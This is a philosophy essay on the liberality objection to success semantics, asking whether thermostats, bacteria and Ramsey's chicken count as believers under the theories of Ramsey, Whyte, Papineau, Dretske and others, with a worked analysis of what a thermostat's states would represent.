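# Do Thermostats and Bacteria Have Beliefs? The Liberality Objection to Success Semantics

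## What success semantics claims, and why thermostats seem to qualify as believers

According to success semantics, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a belief is true under just those conditions in which the actions it causes succeed, meaning that they get the believer what she wants. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, sketched the idea in 1927 in "Facts and Propositions", and J. T. Whyte developed it into a general theory in the early 1990s. It appeals partly because it might explain how brain tissue can be about anything, using only facts about causes, behaviour and results.

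The simplicity of success semantics also creates a problem. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room is cold, and a bacterium swims towards sugar. Each contains a state that produces the right result provided the world is a certain way, and if that is all it takes to have a belief, then thermostats and bacteria have beliefs. Most people find this absurd. The liberality objection is that success semantics implies that far too many things have beliefs. How serious the objection is depends on what a believer needs besides successful behaviour.

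### Belief, desire and content

A belief, in the philosopher's sense, is any state of taking the world to be a certain way, such as that it is raining or that the fridge is empty. A desire is a state that moves someone to bring something about. Beliefs and desires produce behaviour together. In an example from Shojaeenejad's *Success Semantics* (2017), a person who believes there is a desk in his room, and who wants exactly one desk there, turns down a friend's offer of another. If he had the same desire but not the belief, he would accept.

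The content of a state is what it represents about the world. The belief in the example has the content that there is a desk in the room. Its truth condition is what has to hold for it to be true, in this case that the room contains a desk. Desires instead have fulfilment conditions, which are the outcomes that would satisfy them. If a thief takes the desk overnight, the belief keeps its content but becomes false. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and a theory of content has to allow for it.

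As Papineau points out in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), a belief could never be false if it were simply about whatever causes it. My belief that there is an ice cream in front of me usually comes from ice creams, but a good plastic one will produce it too. The belief would then be about real ice creams, plastic ones and anything else that might fool me. Success semantics avoids this problem by basing truth conditions on a belief's effects instead of its causes. Someone who wants ice cream and bites into plastic has not got what she wanted, so plastic does not belong in the truth condition.

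### Ramsey's Principle, Whyte's formula and Stalnaker's definitions

Philosophers have stated the theory in several ways, and the differences matter for thermostats. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (Dokic and Engel 2004) defines Ramsey's Principle as the claim that "true beliefs are those that lead to successful actions whatever the underlying motivating desires". Restated as a claim about content, the principle is that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief succeed, no matter which desire motivates them.

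The last clause matters most. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, leave the hose in the shed if she wants the garden watered, and park in the street if she wants the dust off her car. These actions have different results, but they all need rain to succeed. The belief's truth condition is this shared condition for success, not any of the results. Dokic and Engel add that the principle does not define truth. Ramsey himself held, roughly, that calling a belief true adds little to stating it. The principle explains why a belief has one truth condition and not another. It also covers only full beliefs. A person who thinks rain as likely as not may cancel a picnic, but it makes no sense to ask what weather would guarantee that the cancellation was a success.

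Whyte's 1990 formula is close to this. In the wording that Nanay quotes in *Success semantics* (2012), a belief's truth condition is "that which guarantees the fulfilment of any desire by the ..." which the belief and that desire would together cause. The "would" brings in actions that nobody ever performs, so a belief that never guides anyone's behaviour can still have a content. Ramsey had offered his idea only for some simple beliefs and expressly left out beliefs that people put into words, but Whyte applied it to all beliefs.

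People rarely act on one belief at a time, which is a problem for success semantics. I go to the cupboard because I believe that there are cookies in it, but also that the cupboard is in the kitchen and that the kitchen is downstairs, and if any of these beliefs is false I may not get a cookie. The standard answer, which both Nanay and Papineau set out, treats the problem as a set of simultaneous equations. The cookie belief B1 joins with B2 and B3 to cause one action, with B4 and B5 to cause another, and with B6 and B7 to cause a third. Each action has a condition under which it succeeds, given that the partner beliefs are true. The content of B1 is the constant contribution it makes to these conditions, and the contents of all the beliefs are determined together. But this solution requires a creature that puts the same belief to many uses.

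Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) gives symmetrical definitions of belief and desire. On this account, a person desires that P when she is disposed to do things that would tend to make P the case if her beliefs were true (full text, by way of a paper by Graham Oddie, in the Atheist Ethicist blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 02*, 2018). She believes that P when she is disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true.

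Success semantics faces a difficulty because the contents of beliefs and desires depend on each other. Papineau compares this to solving a single equation with two unknowns. A woman might drink from a glass because she wants water and believes that the glass holds water. Her behaviour fits equally well with wanting petrol and believing that the glass holds petrol, since she would again get what she wanted if her belief were true. The theory therefore needs an independent way to determine what she wants.

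Whyte proposed that a basic desire is for whatever removes the desire in a way that reinforces the behaviour that led to its removal. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions*, a critical paper on this proposal, illustrates the reinforcement condition with a glass of sour milk, which may remove a desire for food but does not encourage anyone to do the same thing next time she is hungry. So the desire was not for sour milk. Fake chocolate is a harder case, because it can satisfy and reinforce as well as real chocolate. Shojaeenejad's solution starts from desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste, and builds up to desires for chocolate. Papineau instead takes the object of a desire to be the result that the desire has the biological purpose of producing.

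### The link between truth and success

Papineau argues that truth is what makes actions succeed, starting from a familiar pattern of explanation. If someone wants G and believes that some behaviour will produce G, and the belief is true, then, other things being equal, she gets G. Her belief and desire are enough to explain why she acted as she did, but explaining why the action succeeded also requires the truth of the belief. The pattern applies directly to beliefs about means, and it extends to other beliefs because people infer beliefs about means from the rest of what they believe, and valid inference from true beliefs yields true ones.

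Papineau argues that lucky successes are not counterexamples to success semantics. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas 2018) describes a traveller who wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. This one success does not make the belief true, because the theory concerns the condition that guarantees success for all beliefs of that type.

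The most discussed objection to the theory is the opposite one, that true beliefs may not lead to success. Suppose I reach for a drink and all my beliefs about the glass are true, but someone has glued it to the table. Robert Brandom argued in 1994 that ignorance threatens success as much as error does, and the list of possible obstacles is endless. Whyte replied that agents also believe that nothing stands in the way. Nanay's answer seems right. If that extra belief is by definition whichever one would secure success, the theory becomes trivial. If it is only what a person needs in order to act, then it is enough that she does *not* believe there is an obstacle, and that doesn't guarantee success.

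Brandom's obstacles raise serious doubts about whether success semantics assigns the right contents to people, whom everyone accepts as believers. The liberality objection is a different problem, because it concerns which things have such contents at all. Solving one problem would not solve the other. A clause about normal circumstances would exclude the case of the glued glasses, but a thermostat in normal circumstances would still do its job, and so would still seem to qualify as a believer.

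### How teleosemantics differs

Success semantics is often discussed alongside teleosemantics, a family of theories that take a state's content from its biological or learned function. For Papineau, a thing's purpose is to do B if it is there now because a past process of selection, either natural selection or an individual's own learning, favoured things that did B. Success semantics on its own does not depend on this history. Dokic and Engel stress that the conditions for an action's success exist at the time of the action, whatever evolution did earlier. The two approaches differ over Swampman, a randomly formed, molecule-for-molecule double of a person, which Lalor discusses in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998). Swampman would reach for glasses and catch trains just as the original does, so success semantics can give his states content at once, whereas the leading teleosemantic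 accounts cannot because his states have no history of selection.

Many philosophers, including Papineau, combine the two approaches. Papineau keeps desire satisfaction because biological purposes alone can give a belief the wrong truth condition. Evolution may have inclined people to believe before a fight that they will not get hurt, because those who believe it do not flinch. The belief then serves a biological purpose even when it is false. But it cannot help satisfy a desire to avoid injury when it is false, and Papineau ties the truth condition to the belief's ordinary role in satisfying desires.

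### The liberality objection

The objection is easiest to assess as an argument in steps.

1. Some states of a thermostat or a bacterium cause behaviour that reaches a goal if and only if some condition p holds.
2. Having a state of that kind suffices for believing that p.
3. So thermostats and bacteria have beliefs.
4. Thermostats and bacteria do not have beliefs.

Since 3 and 4 contradict each other, at least one claim in the argument must be rejected, and critics would reject premise 2 and success semantics along with it.

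Premise 1 is fairly safe if "goal" means only an outcome towards which design or selection has shaped the system. In that sense a thermostat has a goal and a bacterium clearly does, even if one thinks that in a richer sense the thermostat's goal belongs to whoever set the dial. The state of the thermostat's sensor turns the heating on, and this brings the room to the temperature on the dial if the room was colder than that, though the exact condition takes more care to state.

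Premise 2 is the weak point because it misstates Whyte's formula. The formula starts with a belief and a desire and gives the belief's truth condition. It doesn't test whether something is a belief, just as the rule for the area of a triangle doesn't test whether something is a triangle. If you pick a "base" and a "height" for an egg, the rule still produces a number. Dokic and Engel write that Ramsey's Principle delivers truth conditions "given an organism with beliefs and desires", with the normal causal roles of those states already in place.

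Papineau likewise treats whether a creature has beliefs and desires as a separate, empirical question. He thinks that evolution could have built creatures that judged every action directly by its effect on how many descendants they would have, and that it did build insects, which run hard-wired routines and barely adjust them to information about their surroundings. Humans, he argues, differ from both. They go on eating chocolate when they know that it does their reproductive prospects no good, which shows that they have desires of their own, and they can work out that the new shop round the corner will sell it, which shows that they have beliefs. Whether or not he is right about insects, Papineau needs this contrast between creatures that have beliefs and desires and creatures that don't, and the link between truth and success does not supply it.

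The defence works less well for other versions of the theory. Ramsey wrote that any set of actions whose usefulness depends on p in the right way "might be called a belief that p", which reads very much like premise 2. Stalnaker defines believing and desiring, so his definitions do settle who is a believer, but only relative to desires. The state of a thermostat's sensor counts as a belief if, and only if, the setting on its dial counts as a desire, and the definitions give no independent way to decide whether the setting is a desire.

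The desire half faces its own liberality problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire notes that critics find the simple action-based theory, on which desiring something is just being disposed to bring it about, "insufficiently restrictive". Oddie's example is Radioman, in whom a demon has planted a chip that makes him turn on any radio he believes he can reach. He has the disposition, but it is much less clear that he *wants* the radios on.

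Whyte's account of basic desires is stricter. When the room warms up, the state that was driving the heating goes away, but an ordinary thermostat does not become more likely to repeat what worked. It therefore has no basic desires in Whyte's sense, and his formula does not apply to it. Shojaeenejad starts from desires for experiences. If that were the only starting point allowed, the account would be stricter still, because a thing that feels nothing could not have such desires. Both conditions were meant to settle what desires are desires for, not to exclude thermostats, and it would take a further argument to show that they also mark the limits of the mental.

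So if success semantics serves as a criterion of belief, it is liberal, and if it only assigns contents, it needs a separate account of what a believer is. Existing accounts disagree about basics such as whether inner architecture matters. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief*, describes a group of views on which it matters only through its effects. On such views, a thing made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act and react outwardly as a person with that belief does. Papineau, who takes beliefs to be real inner states with a certain role in making decisions, would have to deny that the balsa wood has beliefs, though people on either side could accept Ramsey's Principle.

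### Four ways to reply

A defender of success semantics can accept that thermostats have beliefs, though very dull ones, and argue that this sounds absurd because we imagine them also having worries and opinions. This reply is consistent. González de Prado Salas notes that the theory promises a plausible account of content in animals without language, and the reply fits that promise. But if every device with a feedback loop has beliefs, we learn almost nothing about a thing by learning that it has them.

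Another option is to grant that the thermostat or the bacterium has states with content but deny that these states are beliefs. Nanay does something similar for humans. He applies the success account only to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately precede and guide an action, such as whatever guides a hand towards a cup. These can be correct or incorrect, but he argues that they are not beliefs. This reply distinguishes having a success condition from being a belief, which the objection treats as the same thing. However, it does not explain what separates beliefs from other states with content, and some will object that a thermostat has no content either.

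Most of the debate concerns attempts to add a cut-off, a further requirement that people meet and thermostats do not. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett points out that if nothing constrains when we explain behaviour by thoughts and wants, thermostats easily count as believers, which "makes some people's blood boil". He requires such an explanation to unify behaviour that no single physical mechanism covers. A thermostat fails this requirement because one mechanism accounts for everything it does. Other proposed requirements are learning from experience and being able to use one piece of information for several purposes. A cut-off has to be more than a way to exclude thermostats, and a good one should give some reason why the feature it requires makes the difference between believing and merely working.

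Or belief may come in degrees. Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of this view. He begins *True Believers* (1981) by granting that we "court argument and skepticism" when we credit animals, infants or computers with beliefs, then argues that there is no magic moment of transition between the thermostat and a system that really represents its world, only a very large difference of degree. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online post that applies his work to AI safety, extends this to built systems, arguing that it is better to debate how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent than whether it *is* one. This view avoids drawing a sharp line, but its defenders must still say what the degrees are degrees of, and the obvious answers are the features that others propose as cut-offs.

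## Ramsey's chicken: learning from experience as the cut-off

Learning from experience is a natural cut-off to try first, because it is already part of the example from which success semantics grew. The example comes from Ramsey's half of a 1927 symposium, Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions*. Ramsey thinks that calling a belief true adds little to stating it, so he still has to explain what makes a judgement the judgement that Caesar was murdered and not some other one. He begins with a simple case, a chicken that has had bad experiences with caterpillars of a certain sort and now won't eat them. We can say that it believes these caterpillars to be poisonous, and mean only that it abstains from eating them "on account of unpleasant experiences connected with them".

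For Ramsey, the chicken's behaviour has this content because avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous. He generalises this to say that "any actions for whose utility p is a necessary and sufficient condition" can count as a belief that p, and that the belief is true if the actions are useful.

Experience explains how the chicken came to abstain, but Ramsey's formula concerns only when abstaining is useful, so a chicken that hatched with the same aversion would satisfy it equally well. A thermostat's switching on the heating would too, if that is useful exactly when the room is cold. The formula doesn't mention inner states either. José Luis Bermúdez, a philosopher who works on animal thought, objects that Ramsey conflates beliefs with actions, and *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations* (Foxall and Pinheiro, 2022) reports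 this criticism with approval. If the chicken's belief *is* its abstaining, the belief can't explain why it abstains. Whyte's formula solves this problem by making the belief a cause of the action, but thermostats also have inner causes, so his formula doesn't exclude them.

Ramsey would probably not have objected to such a liberal use of "belief". He calls the term ambiguous and offers the chicken's kind of belief as one sense of it. He grants that this sense is important but sets it aside in favour of beliefs that people express in words or other symbols. He thinks these consist of words together with a feeling of belief, though what matters about them is still their causes and especially their effects. He adds that believing a given thing does not always lead to the same action, and may lead to none. The chicken's belief, by contrast, amounts to one action. So Ramsey separates the chicken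 from people who talk about caterpillars, but he does not do so on the basis of learning, and he sets no lower limit on the chicken's kind of belief.

### Poisonous, nasty-tasting or bad for chickens?

Suppose the chicken does have a belief about the caterpillars. Ramsey gives its content as "poisonous", but his formula yields that content only with qualifications. If the caterpillars would kill a person but do a chicken no harm, the chicken gains nothing by leaving them alone, so "poisonous" has to mean harmful to chickens. Many other conditions also have to be held fixed. When a hawk is overhead, the chicken does well to leave even a harmless caterpillar, and a starving chicken may do better to eat a slightly poisonous one than to eat nothing. Strictly, then, harmfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for abstaining to be useful. Ramsey's defender can reasonably reply that we should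 compare cases in which everything else is normal, but this doesn't help with the next difficulty.

An action is useful only relative to a goal. If the chicken wants to avoid nasty mouthfuls, abstaining succeeds when the caterpillar tastes nasty. If it wants to stay well, abstaining succeeds when the caterpillar would make it ill. The same caterpillars are ordinarily both nasty and harmful, so the chicken's record of success is the same either way. A foul-tasting but nourishing caterpillar would fit the first content and not the second, and whether the chicken was right to leave it depends on what it wanted. The same problem arises with the woman and her glass of water or petrol.

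With people, we work out what a belief's content is largely by seeing how the belief combines with many different desires, as with the umbrella, the garden hose and the dusty car. Ramsey's chicken does only one thing with its supposed belief, which is too little to settle the belief's content. If it also steered its chicks away from these caterpillars, while letting them peck at things that were merely bitter, we would have some reason to prefer "harmful".

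The chicken's history might help settle what it believes. If it learned to abstain because of a foul taste, "nasty-tasting" is the better reading, and if it learned because it felt ill an hour later, "makes me ill" is better. But then the learning, not the success condition, determines the content, and it is not clear that the learning determines it completely. Chickens presumably dislike certain tastes because, over many generations, things that tasted that way tended to be bad for them. Papineau identifies the object of a desire by its biological purpose, so on his view one could argue that the chicken's dislike of the taste is really directed at harm.

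### Bermúdez's version for animals without language

Bermúdez thinks we need something like Ramsey's theory for creatures that cannot talk. In the version he sets out in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Toward an Ontology* (2003), the content of a belief is its utility condition, the state of affairs that would have to hold for the desires associated with it to be satisfied. The content of a desire is its satisfaction condition. He recognises that existing versions of success semantics face a serious problem of indeterminacy, and his first step is to work out how a creature divides its world into objects it can think about.

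Finding the objects is only a first step. A utility condition is extensional, meaning that it stays the same however one describes the things involved. But a creature can apprehend a single state of affairs in many ways, as Bermúdez points out in a companion chapter, *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Modes of Presentation* (2003). In Ramsey's own example, Caesar's death and Caesar's murder were the same event, but a person can be aware that Caesar died without knowing that anyone murdered him. Similarly, even if we established that the chicken's belief concerns the fact that this caterpillar would harm it, we would still not know how the chicken apprehends that fact.

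One could accept this indeterminacy. Bergman, writing about the parallel problem for teleosemantics, argues that the content of some representations really is indeterminate, somewhat as "bald" has no exact boundary, and that this need not spread to states like human beliefs. On such a view, there is no further fact about whether the chicken's state means "nasty" or "harmful". That seems the most sensible view of the chicken as Ramsey describes it. It also gives a reason to doubt that the chicken's state is the same kind of state as a person's belief that caterpillars are poisonous, since a person can wonder whether something nasty is also harmful.

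According to Butterfill's (2004) *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, Bermúdez holds that real thinking requires structured representations and some reasoning about the consequences of actions. A thermostat has neither, and nothing in Ramsey's description suggests that his chicken has them. Bermúdez uses these requirements, rather than success conditions, to decide who is a thinker. His version of success semantics therefore isn't liberal, but its strictness doesn't come from Ramsey.

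Butterfill describes Bermúdez's general strategy as recycling a theory that is too limited to fit human thought by applying it to creatures whose thought is more limited. This works only if the theory's limits match the creatures', and it is not obvious that they do here. Brandom's problem of unforeseen obstacles, for instance, arises for chickens as well as people. Butterfill's main doubt is about Bermúdez's claim that creatures without language cannot think thoughts involving "not" or "every". He finds the argument for this incomplete, and adds that we understand no better what it is for a person to grasp a sentence than what it is for an animal to grasp a thought.

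Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of inferences in an inner "language of thought", was harsher when he reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in October 2003. He quotes Bermúdez's test, on which a desire is, roughly, for whatever would end the resulting behaviour in the right way. A hungry animal wants food, on this test, because getting food ends its foraging. Fodor replies that an animal that also means to hoard may keep foraging after it gets food. Looking at what ends the desire instead doesn't help, because eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them. The peanuts are awkward for Whyte too, since he also requires a desire to go away when it is satisfied. Bermúdez's test is also hard to apply to Ramsey's chicken, because not eating something isn't a bout of behaviour that comes to an end.

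Fodor's broader objection is that Bermúdez confuses what exists with how we could detect it. String theory may be true even if nobody can ever test it, and an animal may likewise have beliefs that none of our tests would reveal. This is a fair warning about cut-offs, because it is easy to confuse what makes something a believer with what would convince us that it is one. But an account of animal minds that gives no guidance about evidence is not much use to anyone who wants to know whether chickens have beliefs, and Fodor himself allows that the problem calls for ingenious experiments.

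### Nanay's narrower version

Nanay restricts the theory to pragmatic representations, such as whatever guides a hand towards a cup. This returns to Ramsey's own restriction and tightens it. It also loosens the link with success, because a correct pragmatic representation makes an action more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind, but does not guarantee success. When I reach for an apple, I have to represent its location, size and approximate weight. If I get these right I will probably get the apple, though it might still explode when I touch it. Animals chase prey and run from predators, so they must have such states too, and Nanay ends his paper by returning to the chicken.

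Nanay's argument that these states aren't beliefs starts from a museum demonstration with goggles that shift everything one sees to the left. People wearing them throw a basketball to the left of the basket, then gradually correct. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to correct again. Nanay argues that during this last stage, whatever guides the throw changes, while their beliefs about where the basket is and their experience of it do not. He concludes that the guiding state is not a belief, since a belief has to respond to the other beliefs on which it is based.

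The argument is a good one for people, but it is less informative about chickens. It depends on a conflict between the guiding state and what the thrower believes, and a creature with no other beliefs can't have that conflict. But the throwers improve by practice, which is clearly learning from experience, and if Nanay is right, the state that improves is still not a belief. Learning from experience would then not be enough for belief. The guiding state would also have to be sensitive to everything else the person believes.

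The restriction stops anyone from concluding that thermostats have *beliefs*, but a critic can still ask whether a thermostat has a pragmatic representation of the room's being cold. Nanay's account gives no independent way to answer, because for him such a representation is what makes a movement an action. Someone who doubts that the thermostat acts will doubt that it represents, for the same reason. Foxall and Pinheiro see the difficulty in the case of a robot that can pick up a cup. Either the robot doesn't act, or it has mental states of some sort, or actions don't require mental states. They don't choose between these options, and Nanay's definition alone doesn't settle the question. For simple devices, then, the restriction mostly renames the problem, although people feel less strongly about the word "representation" than about "belief".

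The restriction may not even cover Ramsey's example. Nanay holds that a woman who slaps Cary Grant is guided by the same state as if she had set out to slap Archibald Leach, who is the same man, because that state has to represent where the face is, not whose it is. By the same reasoning, the state guiding a peck would represent the caterpillar's position and size, not that it is poisonous, and when the chicken abstains there is no peck to guide.

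### Dretske's argument for learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske made learning a condition of belief. He was trying to explain how a belief's content can affect what a body does when the body's chemistry seems to determine this by itself, which is a better reason for the condition than wanting to exclude thermostats.

His answer distinguishes two things we might want explained. When someone presses a doorbell, the press explains why the bell is ringing now. To explain why pressing that button rings a bell instead of opening the garage, we need to know how an electrician wired the house, and why. Dretske calls the press a triggering cause and the reason for the wiring a structuring cause. He accepts that chemistry supplies the triggering causes of behaviour, but argues that content can be a structuring cause.

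The philosopher Stephen Stich explains the idea with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a bar while a light is on produces food. Some state of the rat's visual system, call it C, occurs when the light is on. At first C has no effect on whether the rat presses the bar, but after training it causes pressing. C took on this role, rather than some other state of the rat, because C indicates the light. If C had occurred regardless of the light, pressing the bar during C would have produced food no more often than pressing it at other times, and the connection would not have formed. C also acquires the function of indicating the light, so it can misrepresent if something else sets it off. Stich describes the result as "a belief, or at least a proto-belief".

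Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's requirements as three conditions.

1. Some type of internal state is correlated with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A thermostat fails the second condition. Its sensor controls the heating because of what the sensor indicates, but only because an engineer knew what it indicates and wired it accordingly. An inherited reflex fails too. An animal has it because a connection helped its ancestors, and the animal would have been born with the same connection even if the state had stopped indicating anything by then.

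Dennett asked in 1991 why learning should matter here when evolution or design can set up the same arrangement. One reply is that without the requirement a thermostat would count as having beliefs, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant from one of Dretske's examples whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin rightly finds this reply unsatisfying, since its only support is the verdicts we want. The argument about structuring causes is stronger, but anyone who thinks that the success of an animal's ancestors explains why it has its reflexes will see little difference between evolution and learning except timescale.

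Dretske's theory also assigns different contents to states than Ramsey's does. In Butlin's example, a bird learns to eat red pellets because they taste good. For Dretske, the state that makes it peck represents that there are red pellets in front of it. If the bird then pecks a red pellet that tastes vile, the peck fails, but on Dretske's account the state represented the world correctly, because the pellet was red. On success semantics, the content would include the good taste, so the state would be false. Likewise, Dretske's content for Ramsey's chicken would be something like "caterpillar of that sort", without any reference to poison. A defender of success semantics can use Dretske's requirement as a cut-off, but adopting his account of content as well would mean giving up success semantics.

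### Chickens that never learned

Suppose one chick learns to avoid striped caterpillars and another hatches already avoiding them. In both, the stripes trigger the same kind of state, which makes the chick turn away. Ramsey's formula treats the two alike, but by Dretske's requirement only the chick that learned has a belief.

Using learning as the cut-off is less arbitrary than it looks if the learner's behaviour responds to evidence and the non-learner's doesn't. But an inherited aversion may fade when the animal finds out that the thing is harmless, and a learned one may be almost impossible to lose, because a chicken that never touches the caterpillars never discovers that they have become safe to eat. If the point of requiring learning is that a believer should be able to correct itself, then the requirement should be that it can learn now, not that it learned in the past. Fodor also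 worries that Bermúdez looks for animal minds almost entirely in what animals can learn. Perception may involve much more elaborate inferences than anything an animal picks up by training, and much of it may be inborn. Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, argues that even the states behind reflexes may be representations, though that would not by itself make them beliefs.

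Swampman, a chance duplicate of a person, poses a harder problem for a requirement about the past. Donald Davidson wrote in 1987 that his replica "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place". Ruth Millikan, a leading defender of teleosemantics, had already denied in 1984 that such a being would have beliefs, because its evolutionary history would be wrong. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 2014) describes Swampman as abnormal in both his individual development and his ancestry, but Dretske's argument from learning depends only on his individual development.

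A swamp chicken, a chance copy of the one that learned, would turn away from striped caterpillars in its first minute. Dretske's requirement implies that it has no belief about them. Dretske (2001), in *Norms, History and the Mental*, discusses the thought behind such verdicts, which is that without selection or learning, nothing fixes how a thing is supposed to behave, so it cannot get the world wrong. He admits that the arguments for this are not entirely convincing. Success semantics can account for error in another way, because the swamp chicken's avoidance can fail to get it what it wants. But this assumes that it wants something, which it doesn't if Papineau is right that desires get their objects from a history of selection.

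Many philosophers find the denial incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues sympathetic to naturalistic theories, which found that this case was the most important factor keeping them from accepting teleosemantics. Their reluctance doesn't refute the theory, and intuitions about creatures formed by lightning may not be worth much. Still, Dretske is right that the swamp chicken's wiring isn't there *because* of what any of its states indicated, but it doesn't follow that the chicken fails to take the caterpillar in front of it to be bad. That seems to depend on what its states do now.

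The learning criterion may also admit more systems than its defenders want. Butlin argues that a trained image classifier, which only assigns labels to pictures, meets all three of Dretske's conditions, and if some plants learn, as certain experimenters believe, they may meet them too.

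## The thermostat: what its "belief" would be about

If believing depends on what a state does now, and not on how the system came to have it, the best test is a device like the thermostat, in which we know what every state does. Dretske's learning requirement excludes the thermostat because it never learned anything. Anyone who thinks a system's history is irrelevant has to find a reason to exclude it based on how it works.

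One possible reason is that beliefs and desires are separate states that can vary independently. A metal strip that bends and closes a switch at 19 degrees has only one state that matters, and it makes little sense to ask which part of it is the belief and which the desire. But most thermostats also have a dial. The sensor and the dial can change independently, and together they determine what the device does.

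### Deriving a content from the sensor and the dial

Suppose a thermostat has a sensor reading s and a dial set to d. It heats when s is below d and otherwise stays off. We can set aside Whyte's reinforcement condition, which the thermostat fails, and treat the dial setting as a desire for the room to be at d degrees. The sensor reading is then the candidate belief, and Whyte's formula should give its content.

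Suppose the thermostat's reading is 18 and the room's true temperature is T. Heating serves a setting if T is below it, and staying off serves a setting if T is at or above it.

| Dial setting | What the device does | When this serves the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | stays off | T is 15 or more |
| 18 | stays off | T is 18 or more |
| 19 | heats | T is below 19 |
| 22 | heats | T is below 22 |

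Suppose the thermostat reads 18. With the dial at 22, heating is the right response whether the room is at 5 degrees or 21, so a single setting does little to narrow down the content of the reading. But the formula asks for a condition under which the device's response works for any desire, so the room temperature T must lie on the same side of every possible setting as the reading s. If the dial has whole degrees only, T must be at least 18 and below 19. If the dial is continuous, T must be exactly 18. If the room were at 18.3 and the dial at 18.2, the device would heat a room that was already warm enough. If the room were at 17.9 and the dial at 17.95, the device would stay off when the room needed heat. So with a continuous dial, the content of a reading s is that T = s.

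This result assumes that the boiler works and that it is colder outdoors than any setting on the dial, since in hot weather the room would warm up without help. Both conditions rule out obstacles of Brandom's kind, and we hold them fixed here. We also have to take the weakest sufficient condition, because "T is 18 and it is Tuesday" would guarantee success too.

The thermostat's "belief" can have false content, as any belief should be able to. Computer scientist John McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) imagines telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. Suppose the candle pushes the reading to 30 while the room stays at 18. The thermostat now fails at every setting above 18 and up to 30. It still works at settings outside that range, but only by luck, like the traveller who caught his train because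 his watch was fast.

A thermostat with a dial has a state that combines with many different "desires", and Whyte's formula gives that state a precise content that can be false. Without the dial, the content would only be that the room is below some fixed temperature. If the separation of belief from desire were the cut-off for having beliefs, adding a dial to a thermostat would turn it into a believer, and nobody who objected to the plain thermostat will accept that.

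The thermostat's desires are all for some temperature in one room, and it has only one way to act on them. Someone who believes that it is 18 degrees in the kitchen can use that belief to satisfy different kinds of desire, for example by putting on a jumper, leaving bread dough to rise for longer or telling a guest to bring a cardigan. So if we want to use the range of desires as a cut-off for having beliefs, the range must include desires for different kinds of outcome. It's hard to say how many kinds would be enough, and any number would look arbitrary.

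### Why so few uses leave the content loose

The derivation also assumed that a dial set to 20 is a desire for 20 degrees. Suppose the sensor always reads two degrees low. With the dial at 20, the device will keep the room at 22. We can describe it as wanting 20 degrees and always being wrong about the temperature. If we take a reading of 18 to mean 20 and the mark "20" on the dial to mean 22, we can equally describe it as wanting 22 and always being right. Both descriptions fit everything the device does. This is the problem of the woman with the glass of water or petrol, except that the second unknown is just a number. The figures the manufacturer printed on the dial favour the first description, but they make no difference to how the device works.

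Dennett goes further, arguing that even if we grant the thermostat half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, then, it can believe only that some A is too F and that doing K would make it less F. Its state is about a particular boiler only because the thermostat is attached to that boiler.

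Dennett then imagines giving the device an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that others can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses its own fuel, finds the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to imagine the device doing any other job, until in practice only one interpretation of its states is left. Variety therefore matters for a reason independent of excluding thermostats, which is that a state with many sources and many uses has much more definite content than a state with one of each.

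### A controller that tracks the weather

The thermostats above store nothing about the world beyond a present reading. A better kind of heating control, called integral control, stores more and is harder to dismiss as a candidate for belief. The device keeps adjusting its output as long as any error remains, as some living cells also do.

Suppose that a room loses 0.1 degrees an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than outdoors, and that the target is 20. Let O be the outdoor temperature and h the heating rate, in degrees an hour. Then in symbols:

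- the room's temperature T changes at the rate h − 0.1 × (T − O);
- the controller changes h at the rate k × (20 − T), where k is some positive constant.

The controller raises its heating rate while the room is too cold and lowers it while the room is too warm. It stores the current value of h and has no outdoor sensor.

The stored rate stops changing only when T is 20. At that temperature the room loses 0.1 × (20 − O) degrees an hour, and T stays at 20 only if h matches this loss. So when it is 0 outside, h settles at 2, and when it is 10 outside, h settles at 1. If the weather warms from 0 to 10, the loss falls to 1 degree an hour while the heater still supplies 2, so the room warms above 20. The controller then lowers h, which settles at 1, perhaps after a few swings to either side. Engineers usually add a term that responds directly to the current error, which damps the swings. That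 term is zero when there is no error, so the stored rate ends up the same.

Anyone who knew how the house loses heat could therefore calculate the outdoor temperature from a state inside the device, as 20 − 10h. With an on-off thermostat, the fraction of time the boiler runs also depends on the outdoor temperature. If the boiler can warm the room by 4 degrees an hour, it will run about half the time when it is 0 outside and a quarter of the time when it is 10. But no part of the thermostat stores this fraction, so an observer would have to time the boiler to find it.

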